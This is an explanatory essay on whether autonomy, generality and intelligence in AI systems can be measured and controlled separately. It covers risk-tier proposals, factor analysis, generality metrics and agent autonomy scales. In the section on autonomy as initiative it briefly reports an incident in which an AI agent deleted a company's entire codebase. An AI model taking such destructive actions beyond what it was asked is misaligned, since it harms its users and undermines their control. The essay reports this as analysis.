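# Are autonomy, generality and intelligence separate dimensions of AI systems? The evidence from tests, training and deployment

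## What autonomy, generality and intelligence mean, and what would show them to be separate

Some researchers and policy groups describe AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, and use these three properties to judge how hard a system would be to control. Autonomy is how independently a system acts, generality is how wide a range of tasks it is competent at, and intelligence is how competent it is at cognitive tasks. A system can have much more of one property than another. A robotic lawn mower works unattended, but it does only one job, which takes little skill. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is better at this than any human, but it can do nothing else and takes no actions in the world.

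In *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposes sorting AI systems into risk tiers by how many of the three properties each one has to a high degree. The rules get stricter as the count goes from zero to three. The proposal uses AGI to stand for "Autonomous General Intelligence" instead of the usual "artificial general intelligence".

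Counting how many of the three properties a system has makes sense only if a system can be strong in one without soon becoming strong in the others. Regulators can then learn something from the count that a single capability score would miss. If strength in one property soon led to strength in the others, few systems would fall in the middle tiers, and regulators could replace the three measures with one. The usual advice with such schemes, to build something capable and general but keep it passive, would also be impossible to follow for long.

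More recent proposals make the same assumption. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) scores autonomy separately from capability because, of two equally capable systems, the one that acts more independently can be much more dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reprints a diagram of the three properties as overlapping circles. It then sets out research on limiting autonomy by confining agents, generality by suppressing dangerous knowledge, and intelligence by matching it to the difficulty of the job. But the same passage opens by noting that the most advanced systems have increased in all three.

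### What counts as strong

The diagram comes from *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a long essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre and the institute use nearly the same tests for whether a property counts as "strong".

The Future of Life Institute says a system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or take "complex real-world actions" with little human oversight. It counts autonomous vehicles and financial trading bots as strongly autonomous, but not GPT-4 or image classifiers. A system has strong generality if it can be applied widely, succeeds at tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. The institute's examples are GPT-4 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games and video games without being given the rules. A system has strong intelligence if it matches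 human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general model must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 meet this standard, but GPT-4 and Siri don't.

Putting the examples side by side shows which mixtures the institute had in mind in early 2025, and also where it left blanks.

| System | Strong autonomy | Strong generality | Strong intelligence | Count |
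|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | no | no | yes | 1 |
| GPT-3 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| GPT-4 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| o3 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| MuZero | not rated | yes | yes | 2 or 3 |
| Autonomous vehicles | yes | no | not rated | 1 or 2 |
| Trading bots | yes | not rated | not rated | at least 1 |

MuZero plays a whole game of Go, a task of many steps, without human help, so a literal reading of the "or" in the autonomy test gives it all three properties. That puts a game-playing program in the top tier, above o3. The institute presumably did not intend this and meant "real-world" to apply to both halves of the test. MuZero's generality also belongs more to its learning method than to any program that someone could run, because the method can learn many games but each trained copy plays only one.

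Aguirre widens the autonomy test considerably by also counting systems that "can easily be made to perform" such tasks. He lists GPT-4 among systems without strong autonomy, but his table of AI capabilities notes that language models can become agents via "wrappers", software that connects a model's outputs to tools and feeds the results back in. Under the wider test, a regulator would have to rate what a model could do after some modest programming, regardless of what the product on sale does. His liability rules similarly let a developer claim a system is "passive" only if its ability to act would remain very limited "even under modest modification".

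### Where the definitions run into each other

All three tests require some competence. A system that loses track of its task after four steps fails the autonomy test however much freedom its owner gives it. The generality test includes learning new tasks, which takes ability as well as scope. The intelligence test is harder for general models because they have to reach expert level across a broad range, so it partly measures breadth. The wording of the tests therefore guarantees some correlation between the three ratings.

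Aguirre's own sorting of abilities shows how loose the boundaries are. His table of what 2024's general models lacked groups reasoning, planning, truth-grounding (not making things up) and flexible problem-solving together as "core cognitive capabilities". A page later, he lists what an autonomous expert-level agent would need and splits the same group across autonomy, intelligence and generality. He puts planning under autonomy, with agency, originality and self-direction. Truth-grounding goes under intelligence, with learning, memory, abstraction and world-modeling. Flexible problem-solving goes under generality, with handling several senses at once and acting through a body. Someone else could as easily put planning under intelligence and learning under generality. Aguirre writes in the table's caption that the capabilities "are not independent" and that a rise in one typically goes along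 with rises in others.

He also gives, in a footnote, a bit of arithmetic that explains why competence and autonomy might be hard to pull apart. If a task has 20 steps and every step has to be right, a worker who gets each step right 97% of the time finishes the task only about half the time (0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times is 0.54). At 99% per step the figure is 82%, and at 90% it is 12%. So a modest gain in ordinary accuracy can turn a system that needs constant help into one that mostly doesn't, with no change in anything that one would naturally call independence. (The sum assumes that mistakes are fatal and unrelated to each other. A system that notices and repairs its errors does better.)

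Other researchers divide these concepts differently, sometimes using the same words with different meanings. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, has two axes, generality and "performance", which it calls orthogonal. It defines performance as the extent to which an agent can operate independently of humans, so intelligence and autonomy share a single scale. In DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework, performance means depth of skill, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes autonomy in that framework as a separate dimension of how people and systems interact. A researcher using the *OS-MAP* scale could not discover that performance and autonomy vary independently, because the scale gives both the same number.

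### Autonomy as an ability, a permission and a tendency

Much of the confusion comes from the word "autonomy" covering three different things.

Autonomy as an ability is the capacity for unaided work, meaning how long or complex a task a system can finish without human help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this capacity by a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. If a coding agent succeeds half the time on jobs that take a programmer two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours.

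Independence granted is how much a user, a product or a law lets the system do without approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that this kind of autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. The paper describes one imaginary agent at five levels, keeping its model, tools, computer and request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same. At the first level, the user plans the work and the agent offers search queries and summaries. At the second, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks between them. At the third, the agent leads and consults the user about direction. At the fourth, the user only approves, and at the fifth, the user only observes. The paper also describes an imaginary agent that has a great deal of independence and almost no ability,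 because it runs all day in the background with nobody watching but can only call a calculator.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) build the same distinction into a procedure for their employer, ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do, from C1 to C5, and then decide what it may do, from A1 to A5. The permission level can't exceed the capability level, so a C3 agent may operate at A3 at most, though the company can hold it at A1. This rule is sensible, but it tends to make the two ratings correlate, which matters for the evidence in later sections. If the five capability levels were equally common, and a company picked each agent's permission level at random from those the rule allows, the ratings would still correlate at about 0.61. A fairly strong correlation between capability and permission in deployed systems would therefore be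 compatible with companies choosing freely among the allowed levels.

Initiative is autonomy as a tendency, meaning how far a system acts or sets itself subgoals without being told to. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites a July 2025 incident, in which an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, as an example of agents going beyond what their users anticipated. Neither a long time horizon nor broad permission describes what went wrong there. According to *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), time horizons capture "directed" autonomy, or how much a system can accomplish once it has been given a task. They don't measure whether it would start a task nobody gave it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) puts something close to initiative at the top of a separate scale for the complexity of an agent's goals, where an agent can generate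 its own goals and interpret vague ones.

These three kinds of autonomy also apply to different things. The independence a system is granted is a property of a product in use, while researchers usually measure capacity for unaided work on a model running with a standard set of tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools. Their warning is about efficacy, an agent's power to affect its surroundings, which they rate separately from autonomy. A model that can only observe scores zero for efficacy, however intelligent it is.

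Existing measurements cover the three very unevenly. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reviews how researchers evaluate agents and notes that the nine benchmarks on one prominent leaderboard measure specific capabilities, such as solving competitive programming problems, instead of the dimensions that make something an agent. Feng and colleagues make the same criticism of agent evaluation in general. So when a statistical study finds that "autonomy" correlates with intelligence, it has nearly always measured the capacity to work unaided, and its result provides little evidence about permission or initiative.

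### Four meanings of "separable"

The claim that the three properties are separate can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

Calling these properties separate may mean that they differ by definition. Height and weight are separate in this sense, and would be even if every tall person were heavy. Definitions and imaginary cases, such as the calculator agent, settle whether such a claim is true, and no data could refute it. If autonomy means the independence a system is granted, it is clearly separate in this sense. If it means the capacity to work unaided, the answer is less clear, because being good at the work is part of what makes a system able to do it alone.

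Calling the properties separate may mean that some system has one or two of them without the rest, which a single real example would show. Besides AlphaFold and the lawn mower, *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, offers an auction-bidding bot (autonomous, but neither general nor very capable), a small language model (general only) and the Go program AlphaGo (capable, but narrow and easy to control). Real systems that combine just two of the properties are harder to find, though o3 was general and intelligent. For autonomy with intelligence, the 2026 Singapore Consensus uses a hypothetical self-driving car that outperforms any human driver. For autonomy with generality but without expert skill, Aguirre suggests a limited but trustworthy personal assistant, and names no product.

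Whether a system can be autonomous and general without being intelligent depends on what autonomy means. If it means permission to act, a developer can easily create such a system by giving a weak chatbot unrestricted use of a computer. If it means the ability to act alone, such a system may be close to impossible, because a general system that makes a mistake at every other step won't finish long tasks in any field. The clearest examples of separation also tend to be narrow systems built for quite different purposes. They show that different combinations of the three properties exist, but not that a developer could give a general-purpose language model any combination they like.

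The claim may instead be that the properties are only weakly correlated across a population of systems, which can be tested statistically with a large table of models and test scores. The result depends heavily on which systems are included. The correlation between breadth and skill could be weak or even negative across a table of lawn mowers, AlphaFold and chatbots, but very strong among language models alone. If developers have made every new generation of models better at everything, any two tests will also correlate across generations, much as shoe size and vocabulary correlate in children because both increase with age. Some analysts therefore use date adjustment, which removes the part of each score that the model's release date predicts, and examine what is left.

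Finally, it may be possible to change one property without changing the others. Testing this requires altering a system's training, tools or permissions and checking whether one property moves while the others stay put. Correlations can't settle it, because properties can rise together even when each could be changed separately. Among cars on sale, engine power and upholstery quality probably rise together because expensive cars have more of both, but a manufacturer can still put cloth seats in a fast car. The properties of language models might likewise rise together because every developer works to improve all of them. Alternatively, training for one property might also improve the others.

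Different policies require different kinds of separability. A regulator who sorts existing systems into tiers needs some systems that have one or two of the properties without the rest. The regulator learns more from three ratings than from one only if the ratings are less than perfectly correlated among the systems submitted for approval. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine all three properties and lighter "safe harbors" for systems that lack one, to push companies toward safer designs. This requires a stronger kind of separability, because it works only if companies can limit one property without losing what they wanted from the other two.

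### How factor analysis finds the dimensions in a table of scores

Most of the statistical evidence comes from factor analysis, a method that explains the correlations among many scores by a few unobserved variables, called factors. Psychologists began using it on human test scores more than a century ago.

The analysis starts with a table in which each row is a model, each column is a test, and each cell holds a score. Because tests use different scales, the analyst first rescales every column to have an average of zero and a variance, which measures how spread out the scores are, of one. The analyst then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns, a number from −1 to 1 that is high when the models that do well on one test also do well on the other. These correlations form a square grid, the correlation matrix R, with ones along the diagonal because every test correlates perfectly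 with itself.

The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the tests that has the largest variance across the models, given that the squares of the weights add up to one. The weights v satisfy Rv = λv, which makes v an eigenvector of the matrix R. Its eigenvalue, λ, is the variance of the models along that sum. The analyst next finds the sum with the largest variance that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until there are as many sums as tests. These sums are the principal components. Their eigenvalues add up to the number of tests, so dividing an eigenvalue by the number of tests gives the component's share of the total variance. A test's loading on a component is the correlation between the two, which equals the test's weight times the square root of λ.

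If every pair of three tests, such as a knowledge quiz, a coding exam and an agent test (a benchmark in which the model acts over many steps with tools), correlates at 0.7, then by symmetry the best sum weights all three equally. Its eigenvalue is the total of any row of the correlation matrix, 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4. The other two eigenvalues are each 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The first component therefore holds 2.4 out of 3, or 80%, of the variance, and each test loads on it at about 0.89. A single score for each model would capture most of the variation in the three tests. Three unrelated tests would give eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1, so a component that holds 33% of the variance in three tests is not evidence that they have anything in common.

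Principal components differ slightly from factors, although researchers often use the words loosely. A component summarizes all the variance in the table, including noise and whatever is peculiar to one test. In a common-factor model, the analyst assumes that each score is the sum of a part due to shared hidden factors and a remainder specific to that test, and tries to reproduce only the correlations. In the example, two tests with the same loading on one factor correlate at the square of that loading, so a correlation of 0.7 implies a loading of about 0.84. The factor then accounts for 70% of the variance, compared with 80% for the component, which also includes test-specific variation. With equal correlations of 0.7, the gap is 0.3 divided by the number of tests, or ten percentage points for three tests and one for thirty.

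Now suppose there are two quizzes and two agent tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.8, and tests of different kinds at only 0.2.

| | Quiz 1 | Quiz 2 | Agent test 1 | Agent test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Quiz 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent test 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Agent test 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

Weighting all four tests equally gives an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.2. Weighting the quizzes positively and the agent tests negatively gives 1 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.4. The differences within each pair give 0.2 each. The largest component now holds 55% of the variance and the next one 35%, so there is a second axis, which separates models better at answering questions from models better at carrying out tasks.

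The largest component still loads positively on every test, at about 0.74. So a general factor, meaning a single factor on which all the tests in a battery load positively, appears even when quiz and agent-test scores are only weakly correlated. An analyst could also describe this table with two hidden abilities, one behind the quizzes and one behind the agent tests, that correlate at 0.25. Fitted as common factors, the two descriptions reproduce the correlations equally well, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. A report that AI models have "a general factor" is therefore weak evidence against separate properties, unless it also states how much variance the factor leaves unexplained and whether the unexplained part has a pattern.

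Chance can also produce leftover patterns, so analysts need a way to decide which are real. With 30 models, two unrelated tests will typically show a correlation of about 0.15 in one direction or the other, which is enough to give eigenvalues of 1.15 and 0.85. Under an old rule of thumb, which is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, the first of these would count as a finding. Parallel analysis is stricter. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor from the real table only if its eigenvalue is larger than that of the factor of the same rank in the random tables. This threshold is high when the table is small, so a study of a few dozen models can easily miss a modest second factor that does exist.

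If every test in a battery is a quiz, no autonomy axis can emerge, however careful the analysis. The independence people give a system is a setting, not a score, so it rarely appears in tables of test scores. These tables also tend to omit the systems that best illustrate separation. AlphaFold, for example, can't sit a law exam, and an analyst will leave it out because most of its row would be blank. The most striking cases of the properties occurring separately therefore come from an almost entirely different set of systems than the correlations do.

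Generality is the most awkward of the three to measure, because no single test could capture it. A model's breadth depends on how its own scores vary across tests, whereas a general factor describes how scores on different tests rise and fall together across many models. A strong general factor can therefore exist even when no model is general. Suppose every model were excellent at coding and hopeless at reading diagrams, and better models were slightly better at both. The tests would correlate almost perfectly, and one factor would explain nearly all the variation in scores. To rate a single model's breadth, a researcher needs a formula that compares that model's scores across tests.

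## Formal measures that separate generality from capability, and definitions that merge them

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose a formula that rates a system's breadth from its own results. Because every system has limited resources and will fail at something, they call a system fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, whatever that level is. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, had earlier illustrated the idea with pocket calculators. An ordinary calculator counts as general at multiplication even though it fails when the numbers are too long, but one that could multiply only even numbers would not count as general.

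### From a curve to two numbers

The calculation needs a difficulty, h, for every task. The researcher plots the system's average performance at each difficulty, ψ(h), on a scale from 0 to 1 against h. This plot is the agent characteristic curve. For most systems, it starts high among the easy tasks and falls as difficulty increases.

Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, taken from zero to infinity.

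Since ψ is a bare share, capability comes out in units of difficulty.

Generality depends on where along the axis that area lies. To find out, the researcher weights each success by its difficulty, M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh, and divides by capability. This gives the expected difficulty, H = M/Ψ, which is the average difficulty of the tasks the system gets right (counting every difficulty level equally). If a system solves everything up to a limit and nothing beyond it, H is exactly half of Ψ. If it misses easy tasks and solves harder ones instead, H is larger than that. The spread measures the excess:

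S = √((2H − Ψ)Ψ) = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is the inverse of the spread, Γ = 1/S.

Suppose agent A solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, while agent B solves half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 10. Both have a capability of 5, because the areas are 1 × 5 and 0.5 × 10. For A, M is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and generality is infinite. For B, M is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and generality is 0.2. Two more agents with the same capability show an intermediate case and the worst case.

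| Agent | What it solves | Capability | Expected difficulty | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | everything up to 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite |
| C | a share that falls steadily from all tasks at 0 to none at 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| B | half of everything up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| D | nothing up to 5, everything from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

On a test with tasks spread evenly from 0 to 10, all four agents would get half the answers right and tie on a leaderboard.

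Spread depends on the units of difficulty, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised generality that runs from −1 to 1. On this scale D gets −1, B gets 0, and A gets 1. Zero means that difficulty makes no difference to the system's chances. (The formula as printed takes the square root of a number that is negative for every system better than zero, so anyone applying it presumably has to handle the sign separately.)

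A low generality score can mean that a system is narrow or that it is unreliable, because the formula doesn't distinguish the two. Agent B might answer every verbal question and no spatial ones, or it might know everything but get a random half of its answers wrong, and its spread would be 5 in both cases. The verbal specialist could finish a 20-step verbal job every time, while the erratic agent would get through 20 steps in a row about once in a million attempts. Only the unreliable kind of system necessarily has a poor capacity for unaided work.

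### What people, animals and programs scored

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to existing and new test results, and checked in each case whether more capable test-takers were also more general. These are eight of the 13 rows in their summary.

| Test | Test-takers | Mean normalised generality | Correlation of generality with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
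| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | people, macaques, neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises (difficulty from neighbours) | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises (difficulty from tree depth) | 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Video games | 23 programs | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |

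Nine of the 13 correlations lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so in most of these groups capability told the researchers very little about generality.

Results on letter series, in which the test-taker has to supply a missing letter, show that capability and generality can differ within a single system. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed the kind of pattern they were built for and missed simple series that followed another. MagicHaskeller, a program not designed for letter series, scored near the middle of the human range on both measures. In the mazes, about 13% of the people did worse on easy items than on hard ones. The researchers suggest that some of them relied on a strategy that suits only certain mazes, such as grabbing whatever is nearest.

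Object recognition is the big exception, with a correlation of 0.92 between capability and generality. People were both the most capable and the most general, while the neural networks had trouble even with lightly distorted pictures. But the correlation is based on only eight groups of test-takers, and the researchers warn that the narrow range of difficulties might have produced it on its own.

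Most of the tests in this table contain tasks of one kind, so their "generality" scores show how evenly a test-taker copes within that kind, not breadth across kinds of task. A program that sorts three species of iris scores 0.75 and people solving mazes average 0.31, although the people can do many other things and the program can't. The collections of video games come closer to testing breadth because the games differ considerably from each other.

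Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo studied such collections in more detail. They gathered published results for about 40 techniques, mostly forms of deep reinforcement learning, on 49 Atari games, and counted a technique as successful at a game if it at least matched the human score. They also used results from a 2015 competition in which 23 controllers (game-playing programs) each played 49 games, with five levels per game and five attempts per level, for 28,175 trials in all. They applied item response theory, a statistical model that jointly estimates the difficulty of the games and the ability of the players from which players succeeded at which games.

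They used an earlier generality formula, which adds up the variance of a player's results within each band of difficulty and inverts the sum. A player scores well if its results are consistent among equally hard games, regardless of which bands it wins. Agent D in the example above, which fails everything easy, would therefore get a perfect score, a flaw that the 2021 formula corrects.

Ability and generality were almost unrelated, with correlations of −0.16 for the Atari techniques and −0.03 for the controllers. The researchers also tried a cruder measure, the inverse of a player's overall variance, which ignores difficulty and correlated with ability at −0.68 and −0.84. By that measure, better players would look much less general, although their results varied mostly because they failed at the harder games.

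The controllers are better evidence than the Atari techniques because each controller was a single program that played games its developers hadn't seen, although it could use a simulator to look ahead. An Atari technique is a learning method that developers use to train a new program for each game, so its generality belongs to the method, as with MuZero. The controllers' results show that breadth and ability can vary independently among programs. But these are game-playing programs from 2018 or earlier, so the same may not be true of language models.

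### How the choice of difficulty changes the answer

All of these numbers depend on how task difficulty is defined. The two iris rows use the same 419 programs and the same 150 flowers. Under the first definition, a flower is hard if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to other species. Under the second, it is hard if a decision tree needs many tests to classify it. Switching definitions changes the correlation from −0.32 to 0.11. The most capable program also changes, from a neural network under the first definition to a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, under the second.

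In a more extreme case, a researcher might rate every spatial question as harder than every verbal one, so that the verbal questions occupy difficulties 0 to 5 and the spatial ones 5 to 10. The version of agent B that answers all verbal questions and no spatial ones would then have the same curve as agent A. Its spread would drop from 5 to 0, even though its answers hadn't changed.

This could easily happen by accident when researchers estimate difficulty from the systems they test. If most of those systems are good with words and bad with diagrams, diagram questions will be rated as hard, and the shared weakness will look like an ordinary limit on capability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that adding many copies of an odd specialist to the group could make the other systems look odd instead. They prefer to derive difficulty from the task itself where they can. For the letter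 series, they used a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence.

Even a difficulty measure that comes from the task can be wrong. The rats had to tell a new odour from one they had smelled before, and difficulty was the number of odours they had to remember, but their success hardly depended on that number. Perhaps the rats had uneven memories, or perhaps the number of odours isn't what makes the task hard for a rat. The generality score doesn't show which explanation is right.

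### A general factor does not make a system general

A general factor describes a population, and it can be strong even when no single system in that population is general.

In the Atari data, none of the techniques reached human level at seven of the games, including *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, and all of them reached it at *Krull*. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had to drop all eight games, because a game on which every technique gets the same result can't help to rank them. Factor analysis has the same limitation, because a test without variation has no correlations. Even a strong general factor in the remaining games would not reflect the seven that every technique failed. This kind of analysis can't detect weaknesses that all the systems share, and one would want to know about those before calling the systems general.

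Weak correlations between tasks also don't show that individual systems lack generality. If every system in a population is perfectly general, any system that solves a hard task also solves every easier one. But if 90% of the systems solve an easy task and 10% solve a hard one, the correlation between the two tasks is only 0.11. In the maze study, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in people's results, but some of those people were very general by the 2021 measure.

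Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes a similar point with athletics. If people took a battery of physical tests such as sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball, their results would probably all correlate, and a factor analysis would find a general factor of physical fitness. Because the battery contains only things that humans can do, this factor would describe differences among humans within that range. It would not show that a fit person can cope with any physical environment, since human bodies are useless on Venus and in most of the universe.

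Chollet also explains why people misjudge machines when they interpret test results as they would a person's. High skill at one task is decent evidence of broad ability in a person but very poor evidence of it in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, probably using abilities that would help with many other things. A chess program may have taken a shortcut that is no use for anything else.

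### Definitions that build breadth into intelligence

Some of the best-known definitions of intelligence leave no room for the question of whether intelligence and generality are separate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted one measure that would apply to people, dogs, robots and chatbots alike. IQ wouldn't do, because an IQ score only places someone relative to a group, and the "group" of machines changes every year. They summarised dozens of existing definitions as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

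Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is agent π's expected reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. The sum covers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

The result is a single number in which breadth and skill can substitute for each other. In a simplified case, there is one environment of each length 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A specialist that earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 0.5. A mediocre generalist that earns half the possible reward in every environment also scores 0.5, so the two are equally intelligent by this measure.

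How much breadth counts depends entirely on the weights, which are justified by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Some weighting is still unavoidable because, according to the "no free lunch" theorems, all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. An unweighted average would therefore give every method the same score.

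Legg and Hutter also assume in their definition that an agent works independently. They use the reinforcement learning framework, in which an agent acts, observes the result and collects rewards. No supervisor approves its actions or helps when it gets stuck. The definition therefore includes no separate rating for how much an agent depends on human help.

Chollet objects to treating skill as intelligence because developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more built-in knowledge or training data. With enough of either, even a system that just looks up the most similar past situation could play any video game well. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some scope of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. This definition excludes skill like that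 of OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game *Dota 2* after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of getting access to it.

This changes whether the usual examples of separation count. The Future of Life Institute considers AlphaFold intelligent because it matches experts at what it does. For Chollet, expert performance at one known task does not demonstrate intelligence, so AlphaFold would not be an example of intelligence without generality. They disagree here only about what "intelligence" means. Under Chollet's definition, a researcher could still separate the properties by fixing the scope and comparing how efficiently different systems learn within it.

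Definitions of generality can also include autonomy. Chollet describes "flexibility", the level of generalisation above coping with new examples of a known task, as handling a broad category of tasks "without further human intervention". A system that could do all those tasks but needed occasional help would not qualify. Any study that used this definition would therefore find flexibility together with some capacity for unaided work.

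### Scales that rate autonomy separately

Other researchers give autonomy its own scale. In DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework, published in 2023, Morris and colleagues rate performance against skilled adults. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" system reaches at least the 90th, and a system at the top level outperforms everyone. The framework classifies breadth as narrow or general and defines five levels of autonomy by the system's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent.

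In this framework, breadth is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, which ties it to skill. Suppose competence means reaching the 50th percentile, and a system ranks at the 40th, 50th, 60th, 70th and 80th percentiles on five tasks. It is competent at four of them. If it improves by ten points on each, it becomes competent at all five, though the gaps between its ranks stay the same. The definition itself therefore creates some correlation between breadth and skill.

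Morris and colleagues also expect higher levels of autonomy to become available as capability advances, and Lassiter and Bent describe the autonomy levels as correlating with the levels of generality. This is an assumption about how the technology will develop, not a finding from a sample of systems. It is fairly plausible if autonomy means the capacity to work unaided, but less so if it means the independence a system is granted, since an owner can keep a very capable system in the role of a consultant.

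Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four scales, each from 0 to 5, and rate four systems on them by judgement.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The profiles differ in shape. Across the four systems, autonomy and generality correlate at −0.43, and efficacy and goal complexity at 0.94. Neither figure means much, because there are only four systems and two people picked them to illustrate a framework. Replacing the car with a general-purpose agent could make the first correlation positive.

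The scales also overlap, because the autonomy levels rise from doing a single task automatically to doing a range of tasks, then most, then all, which sounds a lot like generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the levels from a standard for self-driving cars, where "all tasks" means all the parts of driving. They seem to use that meaning for Waymo, which they give a 4 for autonomy although it only drives. For a general-purpose assistant, it is much less clear which tasks to count.

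None of the four scales measures intelligence in the sense of skill. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but this barely affects its profile, and a considerably weaker Go program would get much the same ratings. The generality scale does refer to "mastery" of tasks, but Lassiter and Bent object that it gives no criteria for mastery. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves say that choosing and validating metrics for the four dimensions remains a significant undertaking. They also expect some changes to affect several dimensions at once, as when better reasoning increases both a system's autonomy and the complexity of the goals it may be able to handle.

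Lassiter and Bent's compendium, from September 2026, sorts ways of evaluating agents under five headings: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (staying consistent over time). Generality has no heading of its own. It appears under learning and adaptation, next to cost and reliability, but a metric for how well an agent adapts to new domains appears under goal-directed behaviour. That heading also includes a scale of "volition", which runs from systems that only respond to prompts to systems that direct themselves, and is the closest the compendium comes to measuring initiative. The headings come from earlier definitions of an agent. They are a reasonable way to organise a literature, but Lassiter and Bent present no scores that would show whether metrics under one heading correlate more strongly with each other than with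 metrics under the other headings.

The human intervention rate, one of the metrics listed in the autonomy section, is how often a supervisor steps in. It mixes an agent's ability with its permission to act, so it is less useful for comparing systems than it looks. An agent may have a low rate because it rarely needs correcting, or because nobody is checking its work. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would also need to record how often the agent made mistakes.

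## Factor analyses of knowledge and reasoning tests

Most factor analyses of AI systems use exam-style tests, because developers and leaderboards publish scores on them for hundreds or thousands of language models. The researchers agree that a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on most of the others, but their estimates of how many factors explain this pattern range from one to eight.

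In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran an early factor analysis of 29 models' scores on 27 tasks from HELM, a large suite of language-model tests. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56. They kept three factors, based on the Hull method, which balances a solution's fit against its simplicity. They named these comprehension (for example, answering questions about a passage), reasoning (such as mathematics problems and abstract patterns) and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). Together, the three factors explained 82% of the variance.

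Larger models did better on all three factors. Instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50). Tuned models are no longer trained to predict the next word of a random tweet, so the language-modelling factor may partly reflect which models had been tuned. The sample was also very small for 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted it badly. The RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.26, and researchers usually want 0.10 or less. A second, Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, sorted most tasks into similar groups.

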